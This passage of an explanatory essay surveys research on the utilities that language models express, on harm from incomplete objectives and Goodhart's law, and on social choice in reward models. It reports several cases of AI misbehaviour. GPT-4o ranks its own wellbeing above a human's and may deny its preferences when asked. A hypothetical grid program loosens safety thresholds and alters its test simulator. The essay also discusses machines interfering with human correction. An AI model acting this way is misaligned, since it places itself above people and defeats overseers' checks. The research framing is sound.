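for each one. An exchange rate is then the number of lives in one country that has the same utility as one life in another. For GPT-4o, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives, and one atheist's life was worth roughly ten Christian lives. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people if someone asks it outright.

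The logarithm makes these rates easy to misread. When two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), so it depends on how much the model responds to the number of lives as well as on how much it favours one country. Suppose b is 0.69 higher for Japan than for the United States. If a is 1, one Japanese life is worth two American lives. If a is 0.3, it is worth ten, although the model is no more likely to choose one Japanese life over one American life than when a is 1. A high rate may therefore mean that the model hardly distinguishes one death from ten, rather than that it is prejudiced. Either fault would be serious in a program that dispatched ambulances.

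The researchers also measured the models' utilities for 150 American policy proposals and compared them with those of more than 30 politicians and party averages, as simulated by another language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the models clustered together on the left. The comparison therefore shows where the models stand relative to Llama's impression of American politics.

GPT-4o's choices about money over time followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. On such a curve, an amount t months away might be worth 1/(1 + 0.1t) of its face value. Someone with this curve prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a year, because the $1,500 is worth only $682 to her today. But she prefers $1,500 in three years to $1,000 in two, because today they are worth $326 and $294 to her. After two years, she will change her mind and take the $1,000. A planner that valued outcomes like this would have the problem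 Kydland and Prescott described, because it would keep abandoning its best plans. DICE avoids this by discounting welfare at a constant rate.

More capable models had more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to training on overlapping text. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that 20 newer models from ten providers also had broadly the same preferences about which questions to answer and which tasks to do. If models share preferences about social outcomes too, asking a second model may not correct the first one's slant.

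### Order, wording and the option to abstain

Other researchers doubt that these utilities belong to the model at all. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five leading models of the time 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They changed only the format, by reversing the order of the answers or by asking for an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human surveys, so the format could change which country's opinions a model seemed closer to.

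Khan and colleagues also repeated part of the work on utilities. Their only change was to add indifference as an answer the model could give, and the main findings did not replicate.

Mazeika and colleagues explain the effect of order by saying that a model with no clear preference tends to choose the same letter whichever option comes first. GPT-4o favoured "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic, favoured "B". Averaging the results from both orders turns this into a 50–50 split, which their method records as indifference. This averaging also made the utilities much better at predicting other choices, as we would expect if the explanation is right.

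A model that chooses Japan whichever option is listed first may still call the lives equal when it can, so its consistency is weak evidence that it values them differently. Its forced choice could be a tie-breaker, like the weights in Freedman's kidney exchange, which never gave up a transplant to favour a patient. But a tie-breaker would have no effect when the numbers of lives differed, and GPT-4o's exchange rates come from choices in which they did. So either the model would give up several American lives for one Japanese life, or the numbers had little effect on its choices. An answer of "equal" wouldn't settle the question either, because the model may have learned that this is the acceptable answer. Researchers would need to test how the model allocates something when it can also split it or draw lots.

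### The same question in a different task

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to the questions affected the utilities. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions within long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version hardly changed. But in all these tests, the model was still answering a direct question about what it preferred.

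In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared these choices with the models' answers when asked directly. The 50 outcomes included deaths averted in seven regions of the world, sums of money, a nuclear war and the model's own shutdown.

The overall order of outcomes was very stable across tasks, though the details were much less so. The rankings in different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96. Saving lives ranked above receiving money, for example, and receiving money above debt.

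| Model | Outcomes whose rank changed between tasks | Largest exchange rate ÷ smallest, for the median pair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 70% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3.68 |

Rankings of human lives, animals and the model's own survival varied most. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings.

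The last column somewhat overstates the problem. It compares the highest of five estimates with the lowest, so it would be above 1 by chance alone. Between two typical tasks, the rate changed by a factor of about 1.55. Some rates changed far more, but they are ratios of utilities, which become very large when the outcome in the denominator is almost neutral. In a separate test on rankings of countries, though, Trhlik and colleagues compared the effect of changing the task with the effect of rewording alone. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, while rewording did so in 10%.

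A model may have one underlying ranking of outcomes even if its writing favors different outcomes in different formats. When it writes a Reddit post, it may be guessing what its user wants to say, much as a speechwriter argues for different policies on behalf of different clients. Trhlik and colleagues leave this possibility open. Even if it is true, someone who tested the model's safety only by asking the question directly couldn't rely on the result when using the model to write news.

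A stable utility in a model would have to stay the same when the task or wording changes, and change sensibly with the numbers involved. It should also respond predictably to pressure. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) tests this by adding a consideration that favours one group and then a matching one that favours the other, in tasks such as emergency triage. Suppose a model normally chooses each group half the time. If the first consideration raises one group's share to 55% and the second raises the other's to 80%, the model is easier to sway toward the second group, which the even split didn't show. The utility should also predict what the model does outside the questionnaire.

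### Do the rankings predict behaviour?

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their actions show. The forced choices in "Utility Engineering" are mainly stated preferences, because the letter the model picks has no effect on anyone's life. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Their open answers therefore often agreed with their forced choices, but neither kind of question required the models to act.

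Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect their work. They measured the utilities of seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and used them to predict 94.4% of held-out choices correctly. They then had each model write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome was at stake.

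| What differed between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well, or not | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or none | 40.5% |

The models wrote no better for outcomes they had ranked highly. The other comparisons show that the prompts could produce better work and that the judges could detect it. The last comparison also shows that a model may do worse work when that work would pay for something harmful, though the researchers picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

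This is strong evidence that the rankings don't motivate effort. It is weaker evidence that they are harmless, because a surgeon who would give the only liver to a younger patient may still operate just as carefully on an older one. Allocation depends on whom the model picks rather than how hard it tries. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues from the same year, which found that models' preferences did predict which charities they recommended and which requests they refused, though the effects on performance were mixed or absent.

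### Models and the public

A model's ranking can be stable and still differ from the public's. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models with large American opinion surveys. The models' views differed from those of American demographic groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Those models are long out of date, and even then a single political label was misleading. Khan and colleagues point out that some of the models that looked liberal overall gave notably conservative answers about religion.

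*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares newer models with people on decisions about hiring and fair pay. Each question describes an invented person, and the researchers vary details such as religion and occupation to see which ones change the answer. In the survey on pay, people were more likely to call a wage unfairly high if the worker wasn't German. Some models did the reverse, shifting about a quarter of a point on the answer scale towards calling it unfairly low. In hiring, the models favoured women over men, but the human participants showed no such effect. Llama and Mistral models also favoured black applicants over white ones, while Qwen models slightly favoured white applicants.

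So the models didn't simply copy human prejudice, and some may have overcorrected for it. Few people would want a model to match the public by setting lower pay for foreigners, but favoring foreigners is also unequal treatment, and voters haven't approved that either.

In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), models chose between would-be immigrants, and for most countries the applicant's nationality made no significant difference. American respondents in an earlier study had rated applicants from Sudan, Somalia and Iraq lower. The models' result is hard to reconcile with an exchange rate of ten to one between nationalities. The studies may have tested different models, but an application also gives a model much more information than a country and a number, which may reduce the effect of nationality.

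Public budgets would be a closer test of social priorities. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) has GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide social spending in Spain and Germany, a kind of decision that it says earlier research had examined only indirectly. It also cites evidence that exposure to a model's political preferences measurably changes how people choose to distribute money. If so, comparisons between models and the public will get harder to interpret as more people consult models before forming a view.

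### Training a model on a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change how a model ranks outcomes. Their target was the views of a simulated citizens' assembly, because real assemblies choose members by lot to represent the population. For each of 12,746 questions, Llama 3.3 70B played six citizens with ages, jobs and incomes drawn from American census data, and each citizen voted for one of two outcomes. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce the vote shares. On questions left out of its training, the smaller model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political leaning visibly shrank.

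The experiment shows that training can change a model's forced choices and that the change carries over to new questions of the same kind, but not that the new ranking matches the public's. The simulated citizens never discussed anything, and discussion is most of what a real assembly does. The vote is also noisy because only six of them voted on each question. If 60% of the population preferred one outcome, a random sample of six would tie or favor the other outcome 46% of the time. Training on many questions can average out that noise, but it can't remove any bias in how the language model imagines Americans.

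The researchers also made political choices. They assigned every citizen to one of the two main parties with equal probability, so there were no independents. They told the Democrats not to assume far-left ideologies and the Republicans not to assume moderate ones. They may have meant to correct a leftward slant in the simulation, but both instructions push the middle of the assembly to the right.

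### What developers write down

Developers publish some of what they want from their models. OpenAI has had a public Model Spec since 2024. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and replaced it with a much longer one in January 2026. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model uses the constitution's principles to judge which of two answers is better, and these judgments supply the reward for further training.

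The documents mostly concern conduct, such as honesty and what to refuse. They don't specify how much weight to give unemployment or how to trade some lives against others. On contested political questions, both companies want a balanced answer by default, so a question that permits only "A" or "B" rules out the answer the developer wanted. This is a fair objection to judging a chatbot by forced choices, but it doesn't apply to a program that ranks job applicants, because that program has to put somebody first.

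Some companies have asked the public what the documents should contain. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The researchers left out statements on which participants split, such as whether to put individual liberty before collective welfare. This is a reasonable way to write rules most people can accept, but it removes the questions on which a social ranking depends. The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes, and the two models had similar political leanings. In 2025 OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world to judge model answers, and revised parts of its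 Model Spec where their judgments differed from it.

Companies also train models for political even-handedness. Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, gives a model matching requests from the left and the right and checks whether it helps equally well with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The test measures how evenly a model helps its users, not how it ranks outcomes, so a model could score 100% and still choose the same party's policy every time it had to pick one.

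There is little direct evidence that any of this changes the rankings. Trhlik and colleagues argue that the later stages of training mostly affect style and leave the values a model absorbed from its original training text largely unchanged. The simulated assembly is evidence against the strongest version of that claim, since a fairly simple round of training changed most of the choices it targeted. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer trains its models on a published constitution, had the least stable exchange rates of the five models in Trhlik and colleagues' study. It was also the most capable of the five, so the instability may have had nothing to do with the constitution.

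## When an incomplete objective does harm

Nobody can write an objective that includes everything people care about. Anthropic's constitution gives no figure for how many jobs a point of inflation is worth, and Boston's formula had no term for how far a school's start time would move. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) worked out mathematically when such an omission must do harm. In their model, a machine with an incomplete objective may well improve things at first, but if it keeps optimising, it can leave people worse off than when it started.

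### Four attributes and one limit

Their example is a program that selects content for the users of a website. The designer cares about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The true value is A + B + C + D. Users have only so much attention and the page has only so much space, so the model requires

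A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

Because of the squares, each additional unit of an attribute uses more resources than the last. Raising A from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 units, and raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15.

Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer tells the machine to maximise only A + B. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue and little good engagement. If the machine raises A and B together by lowering C and D together, the site passes through these states.

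| A, B, C, D | Machine's score (A + B) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The second row is the best state the site can reach. A designer who checked everything at that point would find that the objective had worked perfectly, but pursuing the same objective further leaves the site worse off than when it began. Early success therefore doesn't prove that an objective is right. The last step is the worst trade-off, because A and B together gain 0.14 while C and D lose 2.

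Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the turning point by each attribute's "sensitivity", the true value gained per unit of resources spent on it. Here an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for A and B and about 0.07 for C and D, so a unit of resources adds seven times as much value when spent on A and B, the attributes the machine pursues. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and after that the machine takes resources from C and D, where they add more value. The objective worked early on because it happened to include the attributes in shortest supply. If the site had started at (7, 7, 1, 1), its true value would have fallen from the first step.

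### The two theorems

In the general model, a state s has L attributes, and the true value U(s) rises with each of them. The machine can reach only states where R(s) ≤ 0. R measures resource use and also rises with each attribute. Attribute i can't fall below a floor bᵢ. The machine maximises a proxy objective that includes fewer than L of the attributes and rises with each one it includes.

By the first theorem, if the machine settles at a state s\*, then every attribute k that the objective omits ends at its minimum, so s\*ₖ = bₖ. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, so it would not yet have the highest possible score.

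That need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the condition for a guaranteed loss. Take the set of states

{s : R(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}.

The set of possible states with a true value of at least u is compact for every u if and only if, for every u, every such proxy objective and every omitted attribute k, there is a threshold B such that the true value eventually falls to u or lower whenever bₖ, the floor on attribute k, is below B. Compact means, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. When the set is compact for every u, a low enough floor can make the loss as large as one likes.

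The website example can't illustrate an unlimited loss, because pushing C below zero would use up resources under the squared formula instead of freeing them. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosophy paper that tests this model, gives a smaller example that can. The two attributes are happiness x and beauty y, true value is x + y, and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), worth 6.6. If beauty can't go below 0, a machine that maximises only happiness ends at (4.25, 0), worth 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, the machine gives up those ten units of beauty to gain 0.07 of happiness and ends at (4.32, −10), worth −5.7.

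### When the omission is harmless

Neth points out that the second theorem shows only that the machine would do harm if the floor were low enough. If beauty has a floor of 0 and the world starts at (2, 2), worth 4, the machine raises its value to 4.25. Many omitted features have such a floor. For example, there is a limit to how noisy a heater can get. Others may not, such as the catastrophic damages that standard climate models largely leave out.

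For an omission to do harm, the attributes must also compete for resources, and the trade-off must eventually lose more value than it gains. In another of Neth's examples, the limit is x + y ≤ 5, true value is x + 2y, and the machine maximises only y. It ends at (0, 5), worth 10, which is the best possible state when neither attribute can be negative. Leaving out x does no harm because a unit of resources always does twice as much good in y. A machine that maximised only x would end at (5, 0), worth 5. So an omission is harmless if a machine with the full objective would have sacrificed the same attribute. It is also usually harmless if the omitted attribute doesn't compete for resources, although the machine may still damage it by accident.

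Neth also finds the theorem's condition too strict, because it rules out any U with a lower limit. Replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))) keeps every value between 0 and 1 and ranks all states as before. The machine does the same things to the same world, but the condition fails. Neth proposes looking instead at the states where true value is highest. If each of them has some omitted attribute above its floor, the first theorem already implies that the machine reaches none of them. This conclusion is weaker, since the machine can fall short of the best without making things worse, but it applies much more widely.

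### Goodhart's law and moderate optimisation

Both theorems assume a machine that optimises its objective as far as possible. A 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart became known as Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neth gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. Research improves at first, but then the staff flood the journals with variations of the same paper.

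How soon this happens depends on the errors in the measure. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ (xi) is the error. Optimising harder means accepting only options that score above a higher threshold m. Suppose G and ξ follow independent bell curves with variances of 4 and 1. For a high threshold, the accepted options have an average true value of about 0.8m. About a fifth of their score is error, but raising the threshold still increases their average true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore call this case benign, even though the score becomes nearly useless for telling the accepted options apart.

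The outcome is worse if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than on a bell curve. An extreme score is then probably due to an extreme error. If the goal has no such tail and the error is independent of it, harder optimisation eventually stops helping. If large errors also tend to occur where the goal is low, harder optimisation does harm. In one version of Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, doubling the threshold cuts the average true value to a quarter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same distinction to the training of general-purpose AI, where the options are the possible settings of a model's parameters. Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that nobody can observe either the goal or the error directly, so it is hard to know in practice which case applies.

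*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example of how a useful score can mislead. A language model gives one of three answers, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, an average of 0.743 when weighted by probability. A flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It correctly ranks the first answer above the second, but scores the rare third answer highest. A model fully optimised for this reward always gives the third answer, so average acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

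Moderate optimisation does better. One method multiplies each answer's initial probability by e^(kr), where r is the answer's reward and k is the strength of optimisation. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In this example, the method gives the following averages.

| Strength k | Average acceptability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.55 |
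| No limit | 0.40 |

Any strength up to about 120 gives better results than leaving the model alone. Another method is a quantiliser, which chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Drawing from the top half of this model's answers averages 0.88, and drawing from the top tenth averages 0.80.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a designer can convey about what people want, some objective containing no more than that amount does better than the best uninformed behaviour, if the machine pursues it with suitably limited strength. The proof requires that, among options that are equally good without this information, some sometimes turn out better than others. They also prove that, under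 certain conditions, a very capable machine with a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a program that maintains an electricity grid's software and scores well for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A less capable program couldn't do this. However, the catastrophe theorem makes the strong assumption that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others. They relax this assumption only by allowing groups of outcomes with equal value, and a machine that generalised well between groups might need far less information.

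Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising a model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, but they still have to choose how strong the limit should be. Finding the best k in the table requires knowing how acceptable each answer is, and the reward was supposed to substitute for that knowledge. A machine limited too tightly will rarely find anything much better than what it did before.

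### Adding the missing terms

A designer who learns what the objective left out can add it, but an objective that includes every attribute can still do harm if the weights are badly wrong. If the website's machine maximises 10A + 10B + C + D, it ends at about (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), with a true value of 15.5, which is below the starting value of 16. With weights of 2, 2, 1 and 1, it reaches 19.0, so a moderate error in the weights does little harm here.

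Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove this for a wide range of objectives in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. An objective can include every attribute and increase with each, yet its optimum can still be the state on the trade-off curve that people like least. In their example, a restaurant's machine counts both meals served and customer satisfaction, but may still sacrifice all satisfaction to serve more meals.

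Testing the objective on many cases does not guarantee that optimising it will avoid harm either. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains collide. An objective can match people's judgments of the other three settings and still rate the collision highest, and a machine that optimises it will choose the collision. Cross and colleagues emphasise that these results show that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

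### Limits on what the machine may change

A designer who can't say how much diversity is worth may still know how little of it would be acceptable. If the machine must keep C and D at 4 or above, it ends at about (5.83, 5.83, 4, 4), worth 19.7. A temperature limit in a climate model works the same way. Such hard constraints need no weight, but the machine will usually push each protected attribute down to its minimum, so a carelessly chosen minimum can do harm. Attributes that nobody thought of remain unprotected.

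A broader precaution is to limit the machine's impact on everything outside its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted attributes don't change, and the proxy gives the named ones the same value people do, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. But in the website example, the starting state already uses all the resources. With C and D fixed at 7, the machine can't increase A + B, so the site's value stays at 16 when it could have reached 20. If the site had started at (1, 1, 5, 5), with 48 units of resources to spare, the machine would have reached the optimum under the same rule.

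The rule is also hard to apply, because the designer has to list the many things the machine should leave alone, and nobody has written them down. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested in 2017 penalising the machine according to how far the world differs from what it would have been without the machine. This covers things nobody thought to list, but it discourages large improvements as well as large harms. Like a penalty for changing Boston's start times, it also favours whoever does well under the present arrangement.

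### Updating the objective and leaving it in doubt

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let a person intervene at regular intervals to keep the objective, replace it or switch the machine off. In the worst case, these interventions don't help, because the machine could destroy a great deal of community well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacted. The only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. They therefore assume an efficient machine, which lowers an omitted attribute only as far as necessary to raise a named one. If the person always names the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small steps are then sure to improve the outcome until the sensitivities of the leading attributes become equal.

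Combining updates with a limit on impact does better still. At each step, the person names the most and least sensitive attributes and the machine holds the rest fixed. On the website, the first objective could be A + C, with B and D held at 1 and 7. The machine moves to (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18. The person then names B and D, and the machine reaches the best state, (5, 5, 5, 5), without ever having a complete objective.

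This result holds only if a person knows at every step which attributes matter most, and the machine changes the world slowly enough for her to react and doesn't interfere when she does. Wiener's 1960 warning was about machines that don't meet the last condition. People may also not notice that the objective omits something until the damage is done. Marklund and colleagues consider continual updating promising, but leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe.

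A machine can also start out unsure of the objective, as Russell recommends. Suppose the website's machine assigns equal probability to C and D counting as much as A and B and to their not counting at all. If it has to act at once, it maximises A + B + 0.5(C + D) and ends at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), with a true value of 19.0, far better than the 14.1 it reaches when it is certain that C and D don't matter. It can do better still by asking the designer first. If she says they count, it reaches 20, and if she says they don't, it can raise A + B from 12.6 to 14.1.

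But uncertainty protects an attribute only if the machine treats it as something that might matter. If every objective the machine considers gives community well-being a weight of zero, it will neither protect well-being nor have any reason to ask about it. Uncertainty also gives little protection if the machine starts out nearly sure of the wrong objective. If it assigns only a 10% chance that C and D count, it ends at 15.5, the same result as with weights of ten to one.

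### Values outside the objective

Even a perfect objective can give a poor answer if the designer restricts what the machine may choose. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* that decision variables and constraints reflect values too. Their example is a program that sets a regulator's fine. If the designer represents the decision as a single dollar amount, the program can't account for who should decide on fines or how they should deliberate, and the result doesn't show this omission.

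The same is true of the earlier cases. The British liver formula determines who receives each liver, but not whether money is spent on finding more donors. Boston's officials treated the need to keep transport costs down as fixed, although the city could have decided to spend more.

A constraint can also express a moral standard, such as a minimum level of fairness. The standard then takes priority over the objective, because no gain in the objective can justify breaking it. Someone who would accept slightly less fairness in return for a large benefit should put fairness in the objective instead. Choosing between the two is therefore partly a moral decision.

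Measurement and calculation involve similar choices. Laufer and colleagues note that a model of public transport may reduce a bus to its capacity, route and fuel level, leaving out whether a child feels safe on it. When the exact optimum takes too long to compute, designers accept an approximate one, and they may not know how far it is from the best. Designers have to simplify somewhere, so it is reasonable to ask them to state what they left out and why.

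### When the right weights make training worse

A designer can state a human trade-off correctly and still get a worse machine by training on it. Missing a case of pneumonia, for example, is usually much worse than a false alarm. Suppose doctors judge it 99 times as bad. Engineers often put such a judgement into the loss function during training. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared this with training a model on an ordinary loss function, without this weighting, and applying the weighting to its predictions afterwards.

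In tests on chest X-rays, with five training runs per method, applying the weights after training gave an average weighted loss of 0.749, compared with 0.805 when the weights were part of the training. So the model trained without the doctors' weights did about 7% better by the doctors' own standard. Applying the weights afterwards also gave a lower average loss, by 1.4% to 27%, for three other chest conditions and in two tests with everyday images.

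Autor and colleagues explain this by separating two things a model does, learning how likely a disease is and choosing what to report. With a weight of 99, the best number to report for a patient whose true chance of pneumonia is q is

99q/(99q + 1 − q).

With the weights, the model predicts 92% for a patient whose actual chance is 10%, and 99% for a patient whose actual chance is 50%. Both predictions are so high that learning to distinguish the two patients reduces the model's loss very little. Without the weights, the predictions would have to be 10% and 50%, and failing to distinguish the patients would increase the loss much more.

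The finding is recent and has not been peer reviewed. The effect on diagnoses was also smaller than the effect on the loss. By the doctors' weights, the value of the decisions rose by about 6% for pneumonia but not at all for two of the other conditions. Autor and colleagues accept that training with the weights might work better on some problems, such as those where early learning is very easy. But even when the two methods perform equally well, applying the weights afterwards has a practical advantage, because a hospital that considers a missed case 50 times as bad as a false alarm can use the same model without training a new one.

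## Combining the values of people who disagree

Even with an accurate model and an objective that omits nothing, a designer may not know what to maximise, because people who agree about what every option would do may rank the options differently. The designer therefore needs a rule for combining their rankings into one. Mathematicians have studied such rules since the eighteenth century, and economists later built social choice theory around them.

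### Majorities that go round in a circle

Faye, Gus and Hana sit on a town council that can afford one new building.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faye | Arts centre | Bus station | Clinic |
| Gus | Bus station | Clinic | Arts centre |
| Hana | Clinic | Arts centre | Bus station |

Faye and Hana prefer the arts centre to the bus station. Faye and Gus prefer the bus station to the clinic. But Gus and Hana prefer the clinic to the arts centre, so whatever the council builds, two of its three members would have preferred the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

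In practice, whoever sets the order of voting decides what gets built. If the council first compares the arts centre with the bus station and then compares the winner with the clinic, it builds the clinic. If it starts with the bus station and the clinic, it builds the arts centre. A program that switched to any option a majority preferred to the current one would never stop switching.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other voting rule removes the difficulty completely. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and return a ranking for the group, and he set these conditions:

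- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Whether the group ranks the arts centre above the bus station depends only on how members rank those two, whatever they think of the clinic.
- No member is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

No rule for two or more people meets all five. Majority voting can produce cycles, and a dictatorship meets every condition except the last.

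Despite the theorem, majority voting gives consistent results in some cases. If the three councillors were choosing a single number, such as the weight on unemployment in a central bank's loss function, and each preferred values closer to her own favourite, a majority would support the middle councillor's choice over any other value. Cycles can occur only when the options can't be ordered along a line that fits everyone's preferences in this way.

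### How much, not only which

Arrow's rules use only the order of each person's preferences. Suppose the councillors also say how much they value each building.

| Councillor | Arts centre | Bus station | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faye | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Gus | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Hana | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **18** | **19** | **12** |

The cycle is gone and the bus station wins. John Harsanyi, who had proposed the impartial observer two years earlier, gave an argument in 1955 for adding up numbers like these. He assumed that each person ranks gambles by their expected utility, that society does the same, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Society's score must then be a weighted sum,

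W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

The assumption about indifference means that society's score can depend only on the members' utilities. An even chance of two outcomes must also score halfway between them, for both society and each member. Only a weighted sum of those utilities guarantees this.

But Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. If Hana's numbers ran from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, the totals would be 26, 19 and 22, and the council would build the arts centre. Hana's choices can't show which scale is right, because she would make the same choices, even between gambles, if all her numbers were doubled. To set the weights, Boston's researchers rescaled every parent's answers to run from 0 to 1, which assumes that all parents have the same amount at stake.

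*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, partly because they don't have to treat different people's preferences as incomparable. This helps only if someone supplies a scale for comparing them.

### Three to two, or seven to six

Even when we know how everyone ranks the options, the result can depend on the rule used to combine the rankings. If three people rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A, then A beats both B and C in majority votes, each by three to two. The Borda count, named after the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, instead gives each person's first choice 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins.

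Either result is defensible. Three people rank A first but the other two rank it last, while nobody ranks B last. But the points count breaks one of Arrow's conditions, because if C drops out, A beats B by 3 points to 2, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

People can also gain by lying. If A's three supporters pretend to rank C second, A wins with 6 points against 5 for C and 4 for B. The other two people prefer C to A, so they might respond by pretending that C is their favourite. C then wins with 7 points, even though all five people actually prefer B to C.

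### The vote inside a reward model

Developers of chatbots hold a vote of this kind, usually without calling it one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better and pool the replies. They then train a program called a reward model to give each answer a score u, so that

e^(u(a))/(e^(u(a)) + e^(u(b)))

comes as close as possible to the share of people who prefer answer a to answer b. Finally, they train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. (The formula is the one behind the kidney patients' scores, with e^u in place of p.)

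Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained in this way ranks answers by a Borda count, which orders them by the average share of people who prefer an answer to each of the others. In the example with five people, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. C averages 20%. These averages are the points totals divided by ten, so the reward model ranks B first although most people prefer A.

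The proof depends on the fact that, at the best fit, the average share of comparisons the model predicts an answer will win equals the share it actually wins. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted share, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this property to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

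A routine step in preparing the data can reverse the outcome. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers replace a split such as 60–40 with a single label for the majority's choice, treating the minority's answers as noise. The reward model then ranks answers by how many other answers they beat. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A ranks first.

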